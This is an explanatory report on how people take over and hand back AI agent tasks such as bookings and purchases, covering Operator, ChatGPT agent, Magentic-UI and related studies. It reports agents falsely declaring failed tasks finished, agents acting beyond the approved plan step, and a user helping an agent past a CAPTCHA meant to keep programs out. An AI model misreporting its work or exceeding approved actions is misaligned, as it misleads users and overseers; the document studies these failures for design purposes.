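# Human takeover of AI agent tasks, and company interfaces embedded in AI chat

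## Why an AI agent stops before the task is done

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools or operating software. People use agents to book travel, order groceries, file expenses and update accounting records, and much of that work uses websites and programs that companies designed for human users. Often the agent cannot finish the task alone because a person has to log in, choose between two options, approve a charge or repair a mistake. Control then has to pass to that person and usually back to the agent.

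An AI agent booking a trip may have to stop for six different reasons. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. ChatGPT can do this in a "cloud browser", a browser on a remote computer in which the model reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms. According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT by default asks for permission before it opens a new website. If the airline requires a login, the user types the username and password into a separate form that the model can't see, and may also have to enter a security code. If two flights fit the dates, one cheaper and one earlier, the user has to choose between them. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation in the chat before it confirms the booking or pays. If it gets stuck on a page, it asks the user to take over the browser. The hotel's site may also block automated browsers, in which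 case the user has to open the page on their own computer.

### The loop, and where a person enters it

An agent works in a loop. It looks at the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and looks again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that the loop runs until the task is done or the agent needs human input.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents that work in a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, its own last action, any error message, the current web address and a text outline of the page, in which every button or link has a short label. The model replies with exactly one command, such as a click on the element labelled a51. The software executes the command and sends the model a fresh outline. A run ends when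 the model sends a closing message, reports that the task is impossible, reaches its limit of 40 actions, or runs out of time.

A person can enter this loop in several ways that are easy to confuse. When the agent asks a clarifying question, the person only adds information, and the agent keeps choosing the actions. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

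In an approval request, the agent proposes an action and the person allows or refuses it, but doesn't do any of the work. Claude's users can choose which actions need approval, for example by letting Claude read their calendar freely but requiring it to ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic writes that users sometimes stop paying attention to these requests when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore has a mode where the user approves a whole plan at the start.

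In a takeover, the person performs steps of the task in place of the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the announcement of an earlier browser agent, used the word for the moments when the user types login or payment details into the agent's browser. The handoff passes control and the state of the work from the agent to the person, and the handback returns both. After a handback, the agent has to look at the page again because the person has changed it.

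*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), uses slightly different categories: supplying information, giving feedback or corrections, and taking control. It counts login credentials and payment details as information. In a browser, though, the safe way to supply a password is to type it in oneself, because the model can read anything pasted into the chat. So when an agent lacks information, the user may have to take over.

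### Three reasons for a stop

An AI agent may stop because it can't do a step, doesn't know what the person wants, or lacks permission. Each cause needs a different remedy, and better models help with some much more than others.

Figures on how often each reason comes up cover only programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code to classify why the agent stopped itself. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, so about half of the stops concerned what the user wanted. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% and requests for approval for 11%, both matters of permission. In another 21%, the agent stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results, the closest category to a step it could not do alone. Claude itself classified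 the stops. Permission probably accounts for more stops in shopping and travel, since programming rarely involves a checkout page. The figures also exclude cases where people step in without being asked, which are the subject of CowCorpus, a collection of recorded browsing sessions.

#### The agent cannot do the step

Most software suits agents poorly. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) attributes this to ambiguous screens and undocumented assumptions, which people handle by inferring what is missing. A date picker that doesn't respond to the first click is a nuisance to a person but can stop an agent from finishing the task.

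Yin and colleagues measured this in September 2026 by deliberately adding problems to websites. They built working copies of seven kinds of site, including email, shopping, hotel booking and a patient portal, and wrote 519 base tasks. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a single problem added, such as a decoy record, a server error that clears on a retry, or a "Saved" message when nothing was saved. Each problem had to be one that a competent user could notice and work around. The researchers scored each attempt using the site's final data, not the agent's report. An agent passed only if it had made all the required changes and left all protected data unchanged.

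The six main agents read pages as text and ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of those models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7) also ran from screenshots alone and did far worse. The researchers also tested two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B. The strongest agent was Gemini 3.1 Pro reading text. For comparison, people attempted 140 of the tasks, then repeated each one straight after a reset.

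| Who | Tasks | Passed on normal sites | Passed on altered sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 519 | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| People, first attempt | 140 | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| People, immediate repeat | 140 | 80.7% | 75.0% |

The first attempt is the fairer comparison, because the agents carried no memory from one run to the next. The two rates still come from different sets of tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the agent's success rate is close to the human rate when the site works as expected and about 22 points below it when the site doesn't. People also failed a third of the altered tasks on the first try, so a human takeover may not fix the problem.

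How the agents failed matters more for handoff than how often they failed. In 75% of the six main agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the shopping site, received a forged success response and declared the run finished at step five without checking the order's status. The agents had instructions to verify the task before reporting completion. On altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. An agent that is visibly stuck can ask for help, but one that wrongly declares a run finished doesn't ask anyone to take over, and the user finds out later that the return never went through. Yin and colleagues suggest having the agent re-read the relevant page before it finishes, which looks more promising than giving it extra steps.

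Inability should cause fewer stops as models improve, but it still stops newer models than these. In *The Last Mile to the Real World*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 46 practical tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model completed 9 when it ran in its maker's own coding agent. When connected to the researchers' system, in which every tool comes with a language model that knows how to apply it, they completed 39 and 35 respectively. The researchers built both the tasks and the system, and some of the gap may reflect access to services rather than skill. But the models stayed the same, so better tools can prevent some of these stops without a better model.

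#### The agent does not know what the person wants

In the expense example, the nightly cap was a fact that Claude could look up once it had the go-ahead. The choice between a cheap flight and an early one depends on the user's preference. Asking the user about everything would save no time, but an agent that never asks will eventually book the wrong flight. Anthropic distinguishes questions an agent can research itself from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer, and describes telling them apart as one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

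Training seems to affect how often an agent pauses. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, although Anthropic concedes that some of those questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. A better model can also infer more from a user's past trips, but it cannot infer a preference the user has not formed yet. The agent has to ask a user who has never considered, for example, whether leaving at noon is worth another €60.

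#### The agent is not permitted to do the step

Payment is the clearest case. *Article 97 Authentication*, part of the EU's payment services directive, requires payment providers to apply strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment. The law firm Ashurst reads this as covering payments that an AI agent initiates for someone. On that reading, the payer's provider must authenticate the payer by two of three elements: knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). Unless an exemption applies, the customer still has to authenticate, however capable the model is.

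Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that treating the agent's purchase as a payment that the merchant initiated, as with a subscription, would not get around this. In Berryman's reading of the EU's new payments regulation, a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. A standing mandate from the customer to the merchant itself would still work, with authentication when the customer sets it up remotely with the payment provider's involvement. The regulation is not yet law, though the EU's Council adopted its position on it on 29 October 2026. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). Providers would still have to work out how to verify that an agent is legitimate and that a payment matches the payer's instructions, among other things, according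 to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Meanwhile, shops and AI companies can agree on how to pass a checkout to the buyer, as they do in the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases through agents.

Other prohibitions come from companies. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes the company as saying that it trained the agent to refuse bank transfers outright. Actions that nobody can undo from within the system are rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, which are a model's structured requests to run functions in other software. But a purchase or booking often ends with such an action.

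Websites set limits too. In Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025), a reviewer who let ChatGPT's agent order groceries also describes helping it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. A better model might well solve the puzzle, but it would still lack the site owner's permission. OpenAI asks the operators of sites that block its browser to add it to a list of permitted visitors.

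Sometimes the law requires a specific person to act. The U.S. State Department's *Online Nonimmigrant Visa Application (DS-160)* takes about 90 minutes to fill in, and other people may help, but the applicant must personally click "Sign Application" unless an exemption applies. The form also times out after 20 minutes of inactivity and discards unsaved work, so an agent could lose progress while waiting for its user.

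### The last-mile problem

The visa form is a good example of the last-mile problem, in which an agent does most of a task but cannot complete the final or decisive part without a person. "Last" is slightly misleading, since the step can come early, such as a login in the second minute. The result still depends on that step, so ninety minutes of correct answers don't help the applicant until a person makes the required click.

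People also use "last mile" in other ways. Those who install AI in companies often mean getting a model's output into old software that has no API (an interface other programs can call). Jin and colleagues use it for the step between reaching a resource and applying it to the task's own objects. For example, an agent that has found the right booking tool must still fill in the traveller's dates under the airline's rules. An agent could complete this step with no person present.

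When a person has to take over from an agent, it matters how much they know about the state of the work. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves the human operator to monitor it and take over when it fails, and that monitoring is poor preparation for taking over. Operators who only watch get out of practice and lose track of what the process is doing, which they need to know to intervene well. The failures that reach them also tend to be the hard ones. Current products try to make up for this by passing on information when a person takes over. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes customer-service systems from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that give the employee the conversation history or a summary of it, but finds no evidence that any of them checks whether the employee has understood it.

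### Three arrangements

How much the person has to catch up on depends partly on how the agent and the company's interface are connected. In the trip example, ChatGPT clicks through the airline's website much as a customer would, and a user who takes over gets the same browser in whatever state the agent left it. The airline did not design this arrangement and may block it.

The company's interface can instead appear inside the AI chat. The chat application, such as ChatGPT or Claude, acts as host and displays the company's own screen, such as a seat map or a checkout, in the conversation. With this embedded interface, the person can press the company's real buttons when the agent has to stop, without going to another site.

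An agent can also sit inside the company's application, next to the ordinary menus and forms. The user has usually logged in already, and the agent and the buttons work on the same data. Taking over can therefore be as simple as clicking a button, but the agent then has to detect that the user has clicked it.

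## Taking control of the agent's browser and giving it back

The most direct way to let a person take over is to give them control of the agent's own browser. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 to Pro subscribers in the United States, did this with a button marked "Take over". The agent worked in a browser on a remote computer, and a live preview of that browser appeared in the chat. According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), a usability study of two agents, the user could enlarge the preview to nearly three-quarters of the screen and take control at any point. The user's clicks and keystrokes then went to the remote computer until they gave control back.

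Manus, a general-purpose agent that also runs on its own remote computer, has the same button. Its screen shows past tasks on the left, the chat in the middle and the agent's computer on the right. It also has a progress checklist and a dial for replaying earlier moments, so someone who takes over can see how the agent got to the current page. Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI also has a browser that the person and the agent share.

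### A login and a payment in Operator

Suppose a user asks Operator to restock the groceries. The agent works from screenshots, and when a screenshot shows a sign-in page, it stops and asks the user to take over. OpenAI trained it to do this for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. The user presses a button to take control, types the username, password and any security code into the shop's own page, and gives control back. Operator takes a new screenshot, finds the account signed in and fills the basket.

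When a grocery order reached checkout, Operator asked for a second takeover so that the user could enter the card number. It was also meant to ask for approval before submitting the order or sending an email. On email and financial sites, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise the agent closely. Operator was meant to decline some tasks, including high-stakes decisions such as whom to hire.

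Most of these stops depended on the model. OpenAI wrote that Operator was "trained to" ask for a takeover and "should" ask for approval, which leaves room for it to miss an important step. A separate monitoring model could pause the task, but it was designed to detect suspicious behaviour and might not flag an order for the wrong groceries.

OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered during a takeover. The keystrokes still went to the remote computer, however, and the screenshots started again once the user gave control back. The agent could then see anything left on the page, such as a delivery address.

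### How OpenAI's newer agents handle these steps

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a tool that writes long reports, and released the result in ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, deep research could not reach pages behind a login, and Operator could not write detailed reports. ChatGPT agent kept Operator's confirmations, refusals and watch mode. OpenAI warned users that an agent signed in to a site can share files or change account settings. A user who logs in to get the agent past one page therefore gives it access to much more than that page.

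The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer delegated tasks, could at first do less than Operator. In July 2026 it worked only on public pages. According to OpenAI, it did not accept passwords or complete payments, and if a site required either, the task stopped and ChatGPT returned the page for the user to review. On iPhones, a task sometimes appeared paused even after the user had approved an action, and the user had to reopen the conversation.

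OpenAI added the separate sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can check the web address, preview the form and inspect the live site before typing anything. The username and password then go directly to the remote browser, and OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't store them.

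After the user logs in, the cloud browser stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to type the password each time. Notebookcheck points out that the session cookie is stored on a computer at OpenAI and is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. To remove the cookie, the user has to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

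The user can still take full control when ChatGPT gets stuck, on a phone or a computer, and can ask for a link to the browser at any time. The sign-in form is a safer place to type a password, because OpenAI's assurance about passwords applies to that form and its help page has no similar assurance for a full takeover. Tasks continue after the user closes the computer, so ChatGPT may ask for help hours after the user last thought about the task. By then, a site with a short time limit, like the visa form, may have discarded the work.

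OpenAI has tried to remove the takeover from payments. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details, using a token that replaces the card number. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Every purchase requires a check. Operator required both a takeover and an approval, while Wallet requires only an approval. A fingerprint check also looks harder for a model to skip by mistake than a confirmation request it was trained to produce.

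The first agents to use the wallet were Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). Connected accounts should reduce how many login pages a Dot encounters. Users can contact their Dot by text message or through Slack, so they may not be at a browser when it needs their input. On a phone, giving a fingerprint is much easier than typing a card number into a remote checkout.

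ChatGPT Wallet started with Pro subscribers in the United States. Merchants' fraud filters may still block a payment, as Pogorelec (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The user then has to pay in the ordinary way. OpenAI expects people to delegate more of the purchase over time, so even the user's approval may not remain a fixed part of it.

### How users understood the button

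Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use Operator and Manus. Most were frequent chatbot users, but none had used an agent before. Each had an hour on Zoom, with 20 minutes for each of two tasks, and talked through what they were thinking. The researchers drew the tasks from three they had already found to be simple and doable: planning a three-day holiday with flights and a place to stay, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

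Most participants were reasonably successful, but takeover confused some of them. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides. One participant had expected to see an outline first and thought Operator wanted them to make the slides. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," they said. The button gave this person control without making clear that they only needed to sign in. The newer sign-in form probably prevents this mistake because it accepts only a login.

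Others needed to step in but didn't realise it. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a site's bot detection blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and a takeover button doesn't help much when users can't tell whether the agent is stuck or just slow. People blamed their own computer's security settings, the website or themselves. One participant said afterwards that they could have made up for the agent's failure by taking more initiative in troubleshooting.

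Participants also wanted ways to intervene without doing the work themselves. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus displayed an invitation to send new instructions while it worked, but some participants missed it or worried that a message would make the agent lose its progress. Several thought it would be quicker to start slides again than to have the agent correct its draft. One said an agent had taken longer to remove a block of text than to create the other seven slides.

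These problems barely show in the overall ratings. On the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus 78.0. Operator did worst on slides, the task where it kept asking people to sign in, scoring 69.8 against 90.6 for Manus. The groups were small, and other differences between the products may explain the gap. The researchers suspect that novelty made people rate the products more generously. The study doesn't count how many participants misunderstood takeover, so it shows that the confusion happens but not how common it is.

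Shome and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between finished, blocked and uncertain states, and hand over control when they stall. They also propose measuring how long users take to recover from an error, which success rates don't measure.

### What the agent has to learn at handback

After a takeover, Operator asked users to record the changes they had made before it resumed. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes a model that looks at the screen and acts with a cursor and keyboard. Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered, so it needed the user's record to follow what had happened since the handoff, when the page might have looked quite different.

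The gap is harmless after a plain login, because the next screenshot shows that the user is signed in. But suppose the user signs in to the grocery shop, notices the wrong coffee in the basket, deletes it and moves the delivery from Tuesday to Thursday. Operator's original instructions still include coffee, and the screen now shows the shop's home page, so Operator could easily add the coffee again. Opening the basket first would show that the coffee was missing, but not whether the user had removed it on purpose or an earlier click had failed.

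A useful note to the agent therefore includes changes on pages that are no longer open and any change in what the user wants. Irreversible actions are the most important to include. If the user placed the order during the takeover and then left the confirmation page, an agent that doesn't know this may place it again.

Users won't always write a good note. Someone who took over "just to log in" may not think to mention the coffee. The software could record the clicks and keystrokes, but a complete recording would contain the passwords and card numbers that OpenAI said it would not collect. The software could leave out password and payment fields, but private information also appears elsewhere on a page. Giving users more privacy during a takeover therefore leaves them with more to explain afterwards.

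The sign-in form and the wallet largely avoid this problem because each lets the user do only one thing, and the software can detect when it is done. In a full takeover of the cloud browser, the user can change anything. OpenAI's help page explains how the user takes control of that browser, but not how ChatGPT detects what they did in it.

### The cost of continuing someone else's work

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found that passing on everything in a handoff can make the result worse. Both parties in the experiment were models, so applying the finding to people is an inference.

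The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each fix. One model started and another continued in the same copy of the code. Sometimes a cheap, weaker model started and a stronger one took over, and sometimes the order was reversed. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Run lengths vary, so the researchers timed the switch based on how many steps the first model usually took on tasks of similar difficulty. They used seven switch points between the 5th and 50th percentiles of those step counts. At the 25th percentile, for example, the switch came at the step by which about a quarter of that model's normal runs had ended. They compared only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

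The edited files always stayed in place. The second model also received the full record of the first model's work, a summary of it written by either model, or just a note that a previous agent had worked on the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points.

| What the second model received | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
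|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| No switch: weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| No switch: stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

When the stronger model took over from the weaker one, the full record gave the worst results. It recovered 47% of the gap between the two models for Claude and 36% for GPT, while files alone recovered 64% and 84%. The record of the weaker model's poor work seems to have held the stronger model back. When the weaker model took over, files alone gave the worst results, and the record of the stronger model's good work helped. Summaries gave results close to those of the full record. Each task was run only once in each condition, so the smaller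 differences may be chance.

The rescue was also expensive for Claude. Continuing with the full record cost $1.61 per task, more than twice the $0.72 for using Opus from the start. Abandoning the first attempt and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and would have solved more tasks. For GPT, continuing with the full record cost $0.36, less than the $0.47 for using Sol throughout. The long record made each of the stronger model's steps more expensive. A weaker model's steps cost about the same without the record as with a summary, but without the record it needed 1.6 times as many for Claude and twice as many for GPT, probably because it had to work out again what the first model already knew.

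The summary and files-only messages both mentioned a previous agent, but when the second model got the full record, no message told it that another model had done the earlier work. The stronger model may therefore have done badly with the full record partly because it treated another model's mistakes as its own. The experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of the record itself.

The results also depend on the task. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches, a rescue with the full record recovered 95.8% of the gap for the GPT pair. The stronger model also needed about three fewer steps than when starting afresh, apparently because the earlier searches remained useful. Ganz and colleagues tested only the full record on these questions. Booking a trip may resemble this kind of search more than it resembles fixing code, so the case for withholding the record is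 weaker there.

The programming results suggest that a person taking over from an agent that has gone wrong is better served by the current page and a short account of what happened than by the whole log. Shome and colleagues' participants also found the logs hard to read, because the important steps were buried in uniform text. When the person hands control back, they have often just fixed something the agent couldn't, which resembles the switch from a stronger model to a weaker one. An agent that gets only the changed page may then do worse than one that also learns what the person did. The comparison is loose, because the returning agent still has the record of its own earlier steps and lacks only the person's.

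Starting again was the better choice for the Claude pair, and several participants in Shome and colleagues' study also preferred it. On a website, starting again works only until the agent has done something irreversible. If the agent has booked the wrong hotel, the traveller has to find out whether the hotel will cancel the booking, whereas a programmer can discard the files an agent has edited.

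## Magentic-UI: a system that plans for human help

Operator and its successors call on the user when the agent reaches a page it can't or shouldn't handle alone. Magentic-UI, an open-source system from Microsoft Research, also lets the user and the agent agree on a plan before the work starts, and the plan can give some steps to the user. Microsoft Research released it in May 2025 with the post *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025). Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explained how it works and reported their tests of it in *Magentic-UI* (July 2025).

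Magentic-UI is a team of agents led by the Orchestrator, which writes the plan and assigns the work. WebSurfer controls a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and reads files. The user is also on the team, as UserProxy, and the Orchestrator can send the user instructions just as it can WebSurfer.

### Booking a shuttle

Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The employee types the request, and a draft plan appears in an editor. They correct the booking link and specify the pick-up spot. The agent starts on the booking only after the employee accepts the plan.

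The agent's browser appears next to the chat. If the employee wants a different seat from the one the agent chose, they click in the browser, which pauses the agent and gives them control immediately. They pick the seat and let the agent continue. During a takeover, Magentic-UI prompts users to tell the agent about any changes they make, so it depends on the user's description of those changes, as Operator did.

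The employee then starts a second session that summarises new research papers. Later the system calls them back to enter payment details and approve the booking. A red dot next to a session shows that it needs the user.

Typing a card number into Magentic-UI's browser is less private than it was in Operator. OpenAI said Operator took no screenshots during a takeover, but Magentic-UI shares screenshots, including whatever the user enters on a website, with the company that provides the model. Mozannar and colleagues advise users to avoid logging in to websites through the agent.

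Once the system reports that it has booked the shuttle, the employee reviews its actions to check that it booked the right one. They can then save the plan. A language model writes the saved plan from the full record of the run, including the employee's messages, so the corrected link and pick-up spot can carry over to the next booking.

### The plan and the loop that carries it out

A plan is a list of steps, and each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that should do it. A plan for the shuttle might look like this:

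1. WebSurfer: open the booking link and find tomorrow's shuttles from the chosen stop.
2. WebSurfer: select a seat.
3. UserProxy: enter the payment details.
4. WebSurfer: submit the booking and note the confirmation number.

The steps are in ordinary language so that the user can read and edit them. This makes plans less flexible, because they can't contain branches or steps that run in parallel.

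After the user accepts the plan, the Orchestrator works through it in a loop. In each round it fills in a "progress ledger", which records whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, what the next instruction is and which agent should receive it. In simplified form, the loop is:

```
start at step 1
repeat:
    fill in the ledger for the current step
    if the plan needs to change:
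        write a new plan and get the user's approval
    otherwise:
        if the current step is complete:
            move to the next step
            if no steps are left, give the final answer and stop
        send the next instruction to the agent named in the ledger
```

In the shuttle plan, once WebSurfer has selected a seat, the Orchestrator marks step 2 complete and sends the payment instruction to UserProxy. The user sees it as a message in the chat, and the loop waits for a reply. If all of tomorrow's shuttles are full, the ledger triggers a new plan, perhaps with a different pick-up spot, which the user has to approve.

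The accepted plan controls the agents less tightly than it appears to. WebSurfer can take several actions within a step before it reports back, and Mozannar and colleagues found that agents often did more than the step described. An agent told to select a seat might go on to the payment page. The ledger also records a model's judgement, so the Orchestrator can mark a step complete when it isn't.

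### When the system interrupts the user

The Orchestrator chooses between agents by reading a short description of each one. According to UserProxy's description, the user shares WebSurfer's browser but can't write or run code. The Orchestrator may ask the user to clarify the task or to help when the team is stuck, for example because of a CAPTCHA, but it should do its best with the other agents before asking for help. Because these rules are written in English in the description, a developer can make the system ask more or less often by rewording them.

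Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording by using the system informally. They write that they had no ground truth for the right time to interrupt. Researchers who train a program to pass difficult X-rays to a doctor can check each X-ray against a known diagnosis to see when passing it on would have helped, but web tasks have no equivalent. A question halfway through a booking might save the user ten minutes or only annoy them, and researchers can't tell which from the record of the run. Records of when people step in unprompted, such as CowCorpus, are one possible substitute.

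Trying the other agents first makes sense when a page is broken. It works less well when the user's preference is missing, because an agent can guess. WebSurfer can select any free seat and complete the step, so no failure prompts the Orchestrator to ask which seat the user wanted.

An unusually long running time might be a useful sign that an agent is failing. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs 237 seconds. Mozannar and colleagues did not test a rule based on running time.

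### The action guard

A separate check, the action guard, determines which actions need the user's approval. The developers label each type of action in advance by whether it is irreversible.

| Label | Example | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user to approve or refuse |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets the action run |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model judge whether to ask the user |

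Suppose the shuttle site requires a copy of the employee's staff card. Uploading it always produces an approval request, even if the employee attached the file for that purpose, while scrolling through the timetable never does. A click on "Confirm booking" goes to the judge, which receives the proposed action and the task history and answers yes or no to whether approval is needed. It should answer yes here, because its instructions list purchases, submitted forms and sent emails as actions that need approval. It must also require approval whenever it is unsure.

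The judge could still get a click wrong. For example, the site might have the employee's card on file and complete the booking when someone presses "Continue" on the seat page, even though a button with the same name on the previous page only opened the seat map. The judge could easily mistake the second click for more navigation and let it run, and the employee would have paid without approving anything. The instruction to be cautious doesn't prevent this mistake if the judge has no reason to doubt the click.

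The judge can also make the opposite mistake, so that the system interrupts the user unnecessarily. In a study with 12 users, half thought that the system didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often the judge makes either mistake.

The user can only approve or refuse an action, but four participants wanted to suggest an alternative. The guard also doesn't check whether the action is correct. If the agent is about to book the wrong day, the user can catch the mistake when asked for approval, but only by noticing the date.

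### Tests without a user and with a simulated one

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the agents alone on four benchmarks in April and May 2025. The table compares Magentic-UI's scores with those of the best other system they listed and, where they reported one, the human score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Magentic-UI | Best other system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that may need browsing, files and code | 42.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
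| AssistantBench | Questions that need long web searches | 27.6% | 28.3% | – |
| WebVoyager | Tasks on 15 live websites | 82.2% | 89.1% | – |
| WebGames | Browser puzzles | 45.5% | 43.1% | 95.7% |

Magentic-UI was competitive at browsing, but people did far better on GAIA and WebGames. On WebGames, it wrote a new plan in 52.9% of tasks, close to its failure rate, because each puzzle shows a password only when solved, so a missing password indicates that the task is unfinished. Most real tasks give no such signal, and Yin and colleagues found that failing agents usually report the task as finished.

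To measure how much a person could help, Mozannar and colleagues paired the system with one of two simulated users, language models instructed to respond as a person would. They tested it on 162 GAIA questions, with GPT-4o powering the agents. One simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model. The other was also GPT-4o, but it had a human-written plan for solving each question and instructions not to reveal the answer.

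| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agents asked for help | Requests per task, when they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Knowing how to do the task helped more than being a better model. Accuracy rose by 21.6 percentage points with the human-written plans, but the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Even if every request had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the requests would account for less than half of the gain.

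The simulated user also gave feedback on the agents' plan before they started, and it supplied the final answer when they didn't produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks in that condition. It accidentally gave away the answer in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered. The experiment is therefore better evidence for involving a knowledgeable person in general than for asking at the right moment.

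Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time without being asked. That seems too generous, since a real user rarely has a written solution to hand and may be doing something else when the question arrives. The experiment also doesn't cover the logins and payments that require a person no matter how capable the agent is, because GAIA consists of questions with short answers.

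### Twelve people and three tasks

In the study with real users, 12 people each took part for an hour. All had some experience with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Participants liked planning with the agent and often edited the plan to add their preferences. They took over the browser when the agent was slow or had made a mistake, such as choosing Monday's prices when told to use a weekend day. But CAPTCHAs rejected two participants even when they were in control of the browser.

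The system scored 74.6 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. Nine of the 12 participants found it easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Slowness was the main complaint. Many wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which makes checking its work more important.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the person and the agent together got these three tasks wrong. The tasks and several quotations match the earlier paper, so the sessions appear to be the same. Among runs without technical errors or timeouts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong.

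In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." These users could pause the agent, take over its browser or question it in the chat, but most didn't know they needed to.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then redesigned the display for checking a finished task. The new version listed the task's requirements and marked whether the agent had met each one. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family didn't live in Washington state. Both lists linked to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants used the old and new displays to judge answers from Magentic-UI running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong.

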